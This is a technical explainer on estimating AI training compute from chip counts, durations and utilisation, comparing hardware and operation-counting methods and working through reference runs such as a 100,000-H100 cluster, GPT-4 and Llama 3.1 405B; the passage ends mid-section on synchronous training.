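# Estimating a facility's training compute from a reference run such as a 100,000-H100 cluster

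## How a chip count becomes a training compute figure

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. Researchers use it as a rough guide to a model's capabilities, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and could pose systemic risk. Few developers publish the figure, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. Outsiders therefore estimate it, often from the only thing they can see or read about, a data centre and its chips.

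Those chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), processors that carry out very many multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100 is the best known. Erben and colleagues name the Memphis cluster of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the first installation to reach 100,000 H100s, in July 2024. A cluster of that size is a useful reference because anyone who knows how much compute it delivered can scale that figure up or down for another site. The scaling is simple multiplication, but several of the inputs come in versions that differ by a factor of two.

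### Operations and operations per second

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A training run's compute is the total number of FLOP it takes. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

The plural "FLOPs" can be read as either a quantity of operations or a speed. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* recommends dropping it, and a researcher in the discussion there says computer engineers customarily write FLOPs for the quantity and FLOPS for the speed, so only the case of the last letter distinguishes them. Older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, usually rounded to 10²⁰.

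Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. Chips do this in one instruction, and some software counts it as one operation. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, counts it as two because chipmakers do so when they state a chip's speed. Mixing the two conventions makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

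### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware formula is:

**compute = chips × seconds × peak throughput × utilisation**

Peak throughput is the speed in FLOP/s listed on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the average fraction of that speed the chips reach. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give the same formula for developers checking whether a model crosses the AI Act's threshold.

A small example comes from Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of the institute's database of AI models. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, the V100 being an earlier Nvidia chip with a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilisation the product is

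2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Only the chip-days come from OpenAI. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, reasoning that a large company would have used it in 2020, and also assumed the 30% utilisation. If the true utilisation had been 45%, the estimate would have been 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

Peak throughput looks like the firmest of the four inputs because it follows from the chip's design, but in practice the chip does not sustain it. An H100 has 132 processing blocks, each of which can complete 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle, and its matrix units run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these gives a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) ran one large matrix multiplication continuously on an H100 and recorded an average of 1.35 billion cycles per second, because the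 chip's power and temperature controls kept slowing it down. At that clock speed, even a chip that never waited for data would reach about 74% of its peak.

Chips spend much of a training run waiting. Memory has not sped up as fast as arithmetic, so processors sit idle until data arrives. Chips working on the same model also have to exchange results over a network, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Epoch AI takes 30–50% utilisation as typical for large distributed runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models. When utilisation is the only guess in an estimate and falls within the typical range, Epoch AI rates the estimate as accurate to within a factor of three.

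The European Commission's guidelines include an H100 example that also relies on an assumed utilisation. A language model took 370,000 GPU-hours to train, where a GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether or not it is computing. Using a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and a utilisation of 50%, the Commission estimates about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It asks for estimates accurate to within 30% of the reported value, so if every other input were exact, this one would pass as long as the true utilisation was between 35% and 65%.

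### Counting the operations instead

There is a way to get the total without knowing anything about the chips. For language models of the usual design, it is:

**compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Two of these occur in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction and the computer multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the model to reduce the error. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations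 as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The unused parameters do no arithmetic for that token, so they are not counted. In a dense model, every parameter is used for every token. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

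The formula's main omission is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same text, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained with Nvidia's B300 chips, omits this term because it made up only about 2% of the total. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if training takes place mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The formula can also overcount, because it includes the parameters in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The computer looks up entries in this table without multiplying anything, so careful counts subtract those parameters.

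Epoch AI prefers operation counting whenever the inputs are available, since the hardware formula usually needs a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula to regulators because it is simple, covers any training technique, and lets a developer keep the model's architecture and dataset size secret. The two recommendations are compatible because a regulator can demand utilisation logs instead of guessing, which a reader of papers and press releases cannot do.

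Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods. The results differed by about 1.4 times on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The methods therefore agree only loosely even with good disclosure, and the wide spread means the gap must be larger than average for some models.

Operation counting requires a model's parameter count, and an outsider seldom knows which model is training in a data centre. The estimate for the site therefore has to use the number of chips, their running time and their utilisation. Operation counting can inform it only through the reference run, whose reported figures are the basis for comparison.

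### What utilisation is a fraction of

Developers and researchers report utilisation in several ways, and the differences are large enough to spoil an estimate.

Model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, is the most common measure of utilisation. It is the FLOP per second that the model's arithmetic requires, divided by the hardware's peak throughput. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) takes this definition from Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM language model and expresses it in terms of tokens. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 60 billion FLOP per token, ignoring attention, so an H100 at its 16-bit peak could process about 16,500 tokens per second. If it processes 6,600, the MFU is 40%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that the architecture and the measured speed are enough to calculate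 MFU, so nobody needs to read a sensor on the chip.

Hardware FLOPs utilisation counts every operation the chip executes. It differs from MFU mainly by including recomputation. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so many training programs discard them and calculate them again. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, the chip performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of the six that the model's arithmetic requires, and an MFU of 40% corresponds to a hardware utilisation of about 53%. The AI Act guidelines let developers leave recomputation out of training compute, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves it out of its MFU. Treating a hardware utilisation figure as an MFU overstates the compute, by a third in this example.

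Counters on the chip provide a check on reported MFUs. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, estimate utilisation from the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are busy, corrected for clock speed. One job on 288 GPUs reported an MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet, but the estimate from the counters was 26%. The training software had assumed that the model's experts worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, when the model had first compressed those lists to 512. This error inflated the operation count, and therefore the MFU, about threefold. The corrected MFU was 18%.

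Average MFU also depends on which hours it covers. Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) ask contributors to *CCL-Bench 1.0*, a benchmark for training and serving systems, to record at least five training steps after five warm-up steps. That is a sensible way to compare software, but it measures a system when it is running most smoothly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a steady-state MFU of 21%, and 18% when the average includes the slow steps after each restart. Even the 18% covers only steps that ran, so it excludes time when the chips sat idle while engineers replaced a broken part or looked for a fault.

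Whole-run utilisation accounts for downtime by dividing the run's total model FLOP by the FLOP that all its paid GPU-hours, including downtime, could have delivered at peak. A run with an MFU of 40% that makes progress during 90% of its paid hours has a whole-run utilisation of 36%. A facility estimate needs this figure because an outsider knows at best the run's calendar dates and has no record of its productive time.

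### Number formats and sparsity

An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and at about 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format, since each number takes up half the space. The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally whatever their precision, and Epoch AI applies no multiplier for precision either, so the format affects a training compute estimate only through the chip's peak speed.

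A compute estimate goes wrong when the utilisation figure and the peak come from sources that use different conventions. Ding and colleagues divide by the BF16 peak, whereas *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* defines utilisation using the peak of the format in use. An FP8 run at the same physical speed could therefore be reported as 40% under the first convention and 20% under the second. Either figure works when multiplied by its own peak, but multiplying the 40% by the FP8 peak doubles the estimate.

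Many runs mix formats. Pedersen and colleagues handle this with an effective peak, which is the total FLOP divided by the time the hardware would need if it ran each portion at the peak for its format. With half the operations in BF16 and half in FP8, an H100 has an effective peak of about 1,319 trillion FLOP/s. This is less than the midpoint of the two peaks because the BF16 half takes longer.

A higher peak throughput does not guarantee a faster run. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips that switched at times from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats to BF16 alone. Throughput per chip stayed roughly constant, and the reported MFU rose only because it was now divided by BF16's lower peak. An outsider who doubled their compute estimate after learning that this developer had moved to lower precision would have overestimated by nearly a factor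 of two.

A training estimate should use a chip's dense peak figure, which leaves out Nvidia's doubling for sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip work when two out of every four numbers in a block are zero, and the company publishes peak figures based on this. *peak FLOPS*, a page of technical notes on how such ratings are calculated, explains that the GPU does no more arithmetic in this mode, and that Nvidia doubles the figure by counting the multiplications by zero that the chip skipped. Epoch AI points out that an asterisk marks these figures on the data sheet of the A100, the H100's predecessor, and considers them relevant only to running a finished model.

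The table applies each possible peak to one million H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

| Peak taken from the data sheet | Trillion FLOP/s | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 989 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| BF16, with sparsity | 1,979 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| FP8, with sparsity | 3,958 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The two middle rows give the same speed, so a figure of "2,000 teraFLOP/s" for an H100 in a press release could refer to either, but only one applies to training an ordinary model.

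### Scaling from a reference run

Dividing the hardware formula for one site by the hardware formula for another turns it into a set of ratios:

**facility compute = reference compute × (chips ÷ reference chips) × (peak ÷ reference peak) × (days ÷ reference days) × (utilisation ÷ reference utilisation) × run share**

Run share is the fraction of the facility's chips that work on one training run. It equals one if the estimate is for what the whole site could deliver. The reference run doesn't need a run share term as long as its chip count covers only the chips in the run. Analysts often combine the ratios for chip count and peak throughput by stating a site's size in H100-equivalents, which is the site's peak 8-bit throughput divided by that of one H100.

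Suppose a developer spent 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a 50-day run with 10,000 H100s. A second site has 100,000 H100s and uses half of them for a 100-day run. If utilisation is equal, the second run uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ × 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This calculation doesn't require a figure for peak throughput or a utilisation percentage.

The method is attractive because when both sites use the same chip in the same format, the ratio of their peaks is one, so any error in the assumed peak cancels. The reference run in this example has a whole-run utilisation of 35% against the dense BF16 peak and less than 9% against the FP8 peak with sparsity. Either percentage gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the second site if the analyst applies it to the matching peak. Downtime also cancels if the two sites lose similar shares of their time and the analyst counts days the same way for both, and so does the slowing of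 the chips under heat.

The other errors remain in the facility estimate. If the reference total is 40% too high, the facility estimate is also 40% too high. An error in the new site's chip count, duration or run share likewise throws the estimate off by the same proportion, and run share is usually the hardest of the three to find out from outside.

Cancellation also weakens as the sites become less alike. A B300 has a dense BF16 peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, about 2.3 times that of an H100, but it may not train 2.3 times as fast. The 21% utilisation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* comes from a single run on B300s. The model or the software could explain the low figure as well as the chip does, but the result is reason enough to treat the utilisation ratio as unknown whenever the hardware changes.

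### When an anchor measures anything

An anchor (a reference run used to fix an unknown quantity) can be used to measure utilisation only if its FLOP total is known independently of utilisation. If the total was calculated from an assumed utilisation, the calibration will only return the assumed value.

ImageGPT is a simple example of this circularity. Dividing its 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP by what 2,500 V100-days could deliver at peak gives 30% utilization, which is the figure Epoch AI assumed when calculating the total, rather than a finding about OpenAI's software. The Commission's H100 example returns its assumed 50% in the same way. The circularity is easy to spot in these small examples, but a total can pass through a few articles and a database before someone divides it by a chip count, and by then the assumption is hard to see.

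A reference run can be used to measure utilisation if the developer has published its active parameters, training tokens, chip type and GPU-hours. Multiplying the active parameters by the training tokens, and then by 6, gives the total FLOP used in training. The chip type and GPU-hours give the maximum FLOP the hardware could have delivered. Dividing the first total by the second measures utilisation over the whole run, as accurately as the four disclosures and the factor of 6 allow.

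Many runs fall in between. An MFU reported by the developer is based on measured speed, so it is evidence about utilisation, but it usually doesn't account for downtime. A FLOP total published without its method could have come from either formula. Epoch AI also uses a third method for models about which little is public. It infers training compute from a model's benchmark scores by comparing them with the scores of models whose compute it knows. This total doesn't depend on a utilisation figure, so it would pass the test on paper. But a developer with better data or methods gets higher scores from the same compute, so a utilisation figure calculated from the inferred total would partly reflect that advantage.

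A run that fails can still supply other terms of the ratio. Its chip count and dates show how much hardware a developer was able to use for one model, and for how long, even if its utilisation is a guess.

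## The 100,000-H100 cluster as described in 2024, and the GPT-4 run behind it

In June 2024, Patel and Nishball (2024) calculated in *100,000 H100 Clusters* how much training a cluster of that size could do. They write for SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm that covers chips and data centres. Several developers, including OpenAI with Microsoft, Meta and xAI, were racing to build such clusters, at more than $4 billion each for the servers alone. xAI was still converting an old factory in Memphis into a data centre. No developer had yet trained a model on a cluster of this size, so the article's compute figure is a projection.

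A cluster of 100,000 H100s is projected to deliver about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is about 28 times the source's figure for its reference run, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

### Two totals from the same cluster

Patel and Nishball put the cluster's peak at 99 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 198 exaFLOP/s in FP8, an exaFLOP/s being 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Both numbers are the data-sheet peak of one H100 multiplied by 100,000. For utilisation, they report that AI labs were reaching an MFU "as high as" 40% in 16-bit and 35% in FP8 on models with around a trillion parameters. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, which gives:

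- FP8: 1.98 × 10²⁰ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- BF16: 9.9 × 10¹⁹ × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The article gives only the FP8 total. The BF16 total, calculated from the article's inputs, is lower by a factor of 1.75, because FP8 doubles peak throughput but lowers utilisation. Applying the FP8 figure of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 100,000 H100s over 100 days to a developer that trains in BF16 will therefore overestimate its compute by 75%.

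The applicable total depends on the developer's number format, which outsiders seldom know. In forum discussions in late 2024, one analyst doubted that large developers trained in FP8 at all, since almost none had published such a run. Another replied that SemiAnalysis had claimed most labs did. Utilisation figures published since then for FP8 runs help to judge the 35% figure, but they don't show which format an unknown run used.

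Both totals are also on the high side, because they apply the "as high as" rate, which describes the best runs, to every chip on every day. Patel and Nishball warn that unreliable hardware lowers MFU significantly, and that a large cluster has to keep spare servers switched on. Neither those spares nor the broken servers contribute to training the model. If spares and failures took up a tenth of the chip-hours, the FP8 total would fall to 5.4 × 10²⁶. The chip count is also a round number. One of the network designs in the article has four groups of 24,576 H100s, or 98,304 in all, but that 2% difference is trivial next to the others.

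The choice of format also affects the article's comparison with GPT-4. Patel and Nishball give the GPT-4 cluster a BF16 peak of 6.28 exaFLOP/s and describe the new cluster as a 31.5-fold increase. That ratio divides the new cluster's FP8 peak of 198 exaFLOP/s by the GPT-4 cluster's BF16 peak. Using BF16 for both clusters, the increase is 15.8-fold. Switching to FP8 does speed up training, but by less than the doubled peak suggests. At the article's utilisation figures, the new cluster would repeat the GPT-4 run in 3.6 days in FP8, which Patel and Nishball round to four, and in 6.3 days in BF16.

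### How many chips trained GPT-4

The GPT-4 reference run used about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP in BF16, on roughly 20,000 A100s, over 90 to 100 days. Patel and Nishball give no utilisation for it, but their figures imply about 40% to 44%. The A100's 16-bit peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s, the value that *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a model trained with A100s, uses for its own compute estimate. At that peak, 20,000 A100s could deliver 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which would put GPT-4's utilisation at 44%, or 5.4 × 10²⁵ in 100 days, which would put it at 40%.

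A year earlier, the same firm had given different hardware figures. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) said they had gathered information about the model from many sources. The training figures are in the paid part of the article, and a copy posted on GitHub lists them as 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at an MFU of about 32% to 36%. Recalculating the MFU with 25,000 chips gives 32% to 35%. The later article gave the same total with a fifth fewer chips, so its implied utilisation was a quarter higher.

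This is possible because the total doesn't have to come from the hardware. Patel and Wong describe GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. Each token passes through two of the experts and through another 55 billion parameters that all tokens share. That makes 277 billion active parameters, which they round to 280 billion, out of about 1.8 trillion in the whole model. They put the training data at about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Operation counting then gives

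6 × 280 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² = 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or 2.16 × 10²⁵ with the unrounded parameter count. They don't show how they reached 2.15 × 10²⁵, but the match is close enough that they probably counted operations. If they did, the total was settled before anyone counted chips. Chips, days and utilisation only have to multiply to the right number, and with 20,000 chips instead of 25,000, each one must have done 25% more work.

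Utilisation is then calculated from the other figures, so any error in the chip count or the dates carries into it. In the 2023 article, for example, Patel and Wong estimate that the run cost about $63 million at $1 per A100-hour, which implies 63 million GPU-hours, but 25,000 chips running for 100 days provide only 60 million. Using the 63 million gives a utilisation of 30%, below the range they give.

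The 2023 figure is also loosely labelled. Patel and Wong blame the low utilisation partly on a large number of failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. They also mention slow links between parts of the cluster, and chips that sat idle waiting for work from other chips. A figure that includes time lost to failures is closer to whole-run utilisation than to the MFU of a system running smoothly. The 2024 article's 40% and 35% are the best MFU that labs had reached, so comparing them with the 32% to 36% is weak evidence of whether H100 clusters run more efficiently than A100 clusters.

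Two published estimates of the same job on H100s differ by more than the two A100 accounts do. Patel and Wong estimated that about 8,192 H100s could do GPT-4's pre-training, the main stage of its training, in about 55 days. The Next Platform, a computing trade site, reported in March 2024 on a keynote in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave 8,000 H100s and 90 days for a GPT-4 model with 1.8 trillion parameters. That is 1.6 times as many GPU-days as Patel and Wong's estimate. Huang was comparing the H100 with Nvidia's next generation of chips, so his figure is best read as a benchmark for a model of that size.

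The table gives the utilisation that each account implies if the total is 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Account | Chips | Days | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Nishball, 2024 | 20,000 A100s | 90–100 | 40–44% | – |
| Patel and Wong, 2023 | 25,000 A100s | 90–100 | 32–35% | – |
| Patel and Wong, projection | 8,192 H100s | 55 | 56% | 28% |
| Huang, via The Next Platform | 8,000 H100s | 90 | 35% | 17% |

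The 56% is well above the 40% that SemiAnalysis reported a year later as the best 16-bit figure on H100s, so the 55-day projection makes sense only if it assumes FP8. The last row is less certain than the others because The Next Platform does not give the number of training tokens, and fewer tokens would mean a lower implied utilisation. Scaling the two H100 accounts directly to 100,000 chips and 100 days gives 4.8 × 10²⁶ and 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the second of which is half the figure in the 2024 article.

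### What is known about the GPT-4 total

OpenAI has not confirmed any of these numbers. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety. The report includes charts of performance against training compute, which show that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But the charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so they don't show how many FLOP its training used.

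Other sources repeat the total without independently confirming it. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 25,000 A100s, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI describes this as a rough estimate based on much less information than most others in the database, and notes that OpenAI has not verified the details reported by SemiAnalysis. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP adds that the estimate comes from training hardware and duration. Such an estimate also needs a utilisation figure, and OpenAI has published none. With 25,000 A100s running for 95 days, a utilisation of 33% gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so dividing that total by the hardware's peak output over the same period would only return the same 33%.

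*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) puts GPT-4's training at 57 million A100-hours. The paper takes its inputs from Epoch AI's dataset, and 57 million is exactly 25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 hours, so the figure is a calculation rather than a record of actual usage. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) works in the opposite direction, using the reported compute of large training runs and an assumed 40% utilisation to estimate how big a cluster each run needed. A reader who calculated a run's utilisation from a cluster size in that paper's chart would therefore get back the assumed 40%.

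Another developer, Inflection AI, reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which allows a check from outside this chain. Epoch AI notes that its own GPT-4 estimate would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its previous model, and Inflection-2.5 performed better, so Epoch AI assumes that it took at least as much compute. If that assumption and the 40% are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16% more than SemiAnalysis's figure. The comparison is some reason to think that the total is roughly right, although Inflection may have got its idea of GPT-4's compute from the same rumours as everyone else.

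Analysts still compare facilities with the GPT-4 run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Lee uses the site's 16-bit performance to match GPT-4's training, which avoids the mixing of formats behind the 31.5-fold figure. GPT-4's training compute is still uncertain, so the site could do 11 runs a month at the top of Epoch AI's interval for that compute, or 59 at the bottom.

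### The four-month rule of thumb

Analysts on internet forums have a different figure for the same cluster, which is that 100,000 H100s can train a model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. The calculation uses BF16 and 40% utilisation. Taking four months as 120 days, or 1.037 × 10⁷ seconds, it is

9.89 × 10¹⁹ × 0.40 × 1.037 × 10⁷ = 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

SemiAnalysis's total is 1.46 times as large for the same hardware. Moving from BF16 at 40% utilization to FP8 at 35% multiplies the total by 1.75, and shortening the run from 120 days to 100 multiplies it by 0.83. Together these changes account for the whole difference, as the four combinations show.

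| Format and utilisation | 100 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 at 40% | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| FP8 at 35% | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 × 10²⁶ |

Some forum posts give lower figures. One assumes 30% utilisation and a run of two and a half months, and arrives at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Estimates for a cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore include 2, 4 and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, all correct given their inputs. A total is of little use for comparison without its format, duration and utilisation.

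The assumed training duration is as questionable as the assumed number format, since both 100 days and four months are conventions. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, lasted between 90 days (10th percentile) and 165 days (90th percentile). On 100,000 H100s in BF16 at 40% utilization, those durations give 3.1 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a slightly wider spread than the one between the two number formats.

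### Using the figures as an anchor

The 2024 projection assumes a utilisation rate rather than measuring one. Dividing 6 × 10²⁶ by what the cluster could deliver at peak in FP8 gives 35% because the projection assumes 35%. The same calculation on the forum figure gives 40%, which is also an assumed rate. The two agree at 3.4 × 10²⁶ for 100 days of BF16 only because both assume 40% for that format.

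Patel and Nishball attribute the assumed percentages to "AI labs", and the figures may well reflect what they had heard from developers, but they don't name a run or say what share of the time those runs were making progress. Their later *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) analysed the measured MFU of benchmark runs across more than 2,000 H100s. These measurements are better evidence about the chip, but they come from about a fiftieth as many chips as the cluster has, and a larger cluster has more parts that can fail and more chips that have to wait for each other.

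The GPT-4 run comes closer to passing. If the reported active parameters and tokens are right, the chip-days imply utilisation of between 32% and 44% over the whole run. But the figures for parameters, tokens, chips and dates all come from one firm's unconfirmed reporting, and the firm changed one of them within a year.

That change affects the estimate for any facility scaled from GPT-4, even though the total stayed the same, because scaling divides by the number of reference chips. Assuming equal utilisation, 100,000 H100s would deliver 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days of BF16 training if the reference run used 20,000 A100s for 95 days, and 2.9 × 10²⁶ if it used 25,000.

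The chip count sets a ceiling that is useful for checking other people's estimates. At peak, 100,000 H100s can perform 8.6 × 10²⁶ BF16 operations in 100 days. Reaching 6 × 10²⁶ in that time would require 70% utilisation in BF16, above the 60% that Erben and colleagues give as the top of the range for language models. Anyone who claims that figure for such a run has therefore either assumed FP8 or made a mistake.

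## Llama 3.1 405B: a run whose compute can be counted two ways

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with downloadable parameters, in July 2024 and disclosed enough about its training to estimate the compute both by counting operations and with the hardware formula. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper by Meta's Llama team, gives the model's size, training data, number of chips and MFU. *Llama 3.1 8B*, a Meta model card that covers the 405B model and two smaller versions, gives the GPU-hours. The run is a useful reference because its FLOP total comes from counting operations, so it can be used to measure utilisation. However, it is old by the field's standards and used about a sixth as many chips as a 100,000-H100 cluster has.

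### The two counts

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Operation counting gives

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which agrees with the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reports. The model card puts the training time at 30.84 million H100-hours. At the dense BF16 peak, those hours could have delivered

30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

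Dividing the first total by the second gives a utilisation of 34.5% for the whole run. Meta states its MFU for BF16, so the number format is not in doubt.

That MFU is higher than 35% in all three of the configurations that Meta lists.

| GPUs | Length of training texts (tokens) | Trillion FLOP/s per GPU | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

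Multiplying the GPU-hours by these percentages gives between 4.2 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10% to 25% more than the operation count. The two methods agree well here, given that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average in the comparison by Erben and colleagues. But applying an MFU to every hour of a run always overestimates the compute, and working backwards from FLOP to GPU-hours always underestimates the hours.

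In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) used Llama's MFU to calculate that OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they put at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would need 27.8 million H100-hours at 38%. Meta needed 11% more H100-hours than that for a run of the same size, even though 38% is the bottom of Llama's MFU range. If they had used 43%, Meta's actual total would have been 26% above their estimate.

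### Between 41% and 35%

Meta does not say how many tokens it trained on in each configuration, but 41% utilization is a reasonable figure for most of the run. At that rate, 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 26.0 million GPU-hours. This does not account for the other 4.9 million GPU-hours, 16% of the total.

Downtime can't explain all of the missing hours. Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went on useful training. Even if the GPU-hours include all idle time, downtime explains at most 3.1 million of the missing hours, leaving at least 1.8 million unexplained.

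Some of these may come from the early part of the run. In each training step, a model processes a batch of text before its parameters change. Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens because small batches made training more stable, then doubled the size twice to make training more efficient. The second doubling came after 2.87 trillion tokens, 18% of the total. All three MFU figures are for batches of 16 million tokens, so they don't cover that first 18%, which was probably slower.

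At the end of training, Meta used about 800 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model could handle from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes this stage as following the 15.6 trillion tokens, which suggests that the 800 billion are extra. If so, they add 5% to the compute estimated from the parameter count, and attention, which the factor of 6 ignores, adds more. Going by the model's layers and width, attention on a text of 128,000 tokens takes up to two-thirds as much compute as everything else. Including this stage would raise the whole-run utilisation to 36% or 37%.

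Attention also adds a little compute for ordinary texts. In a benchmark recipe, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for training this model on one text of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than six operations per parameter per token. Attention would account for nearly all of the difference if NVIDIA included the half that a language model can skip because each token attends only to earlier ones. If Meta counted operations the same way when it calculated its MFU, its 41% corresponds to about 38% under the simpler count. An effective training time of 92% would then lower this to the 35% that the GPU-hours imply, though other combinations would also fit.

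Recomputation is unlikely to have inflated the MFU, since Meta had enough memory to train on 8,000-token texts without it.

Finally, the GPU-hours may include work other than training on the 15.6 trillion tokens. After the main training, Meta put the model through six rounds of post-training to teach it to follow instructions and match human preferences. Meta defines training time only as the total GPU time required for training each model, which may or may not include those rounds.

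The smaller models on the same model card give some reason to question the reported GPU-hours. Meta trained each on about 15 trillion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter version took 1.46 million GPU-hours and the 70-billion version took 7.0 million, which implies whole-run utilisations of only 14% and 25%. Small models can be less efficient to train, and attention is a larger part of their arithmetic, but 14% is low enough to suggest that the hours include something besides steady pre-training. An estimate can also be far off if it takes utilisation from a different model, even one that the same developer trained on the same kind of chip.

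An analyst who scales the 405B run to estimate another run does not need to know what caused the gap, because the 35% already includes its effect. The cause matters only if the other run differs in that respect, for example by failing more often.

### Why one broken chip stops 16,384

Almost all large models train synchronously. In the main configuration for Llama 3.1 405B, each group of 128 GPUs worked on one copy of the model. Within a group, the eight GPUs in each server shared the arithmetic of each layer, and the 16 servers worked in sequence, each handling a different set of layers. In each step, 128 such groups processed 16 texts each, then combined their results so that every copy of the model made the same update before the next step began. At the reported speed, a step took about six seconds.

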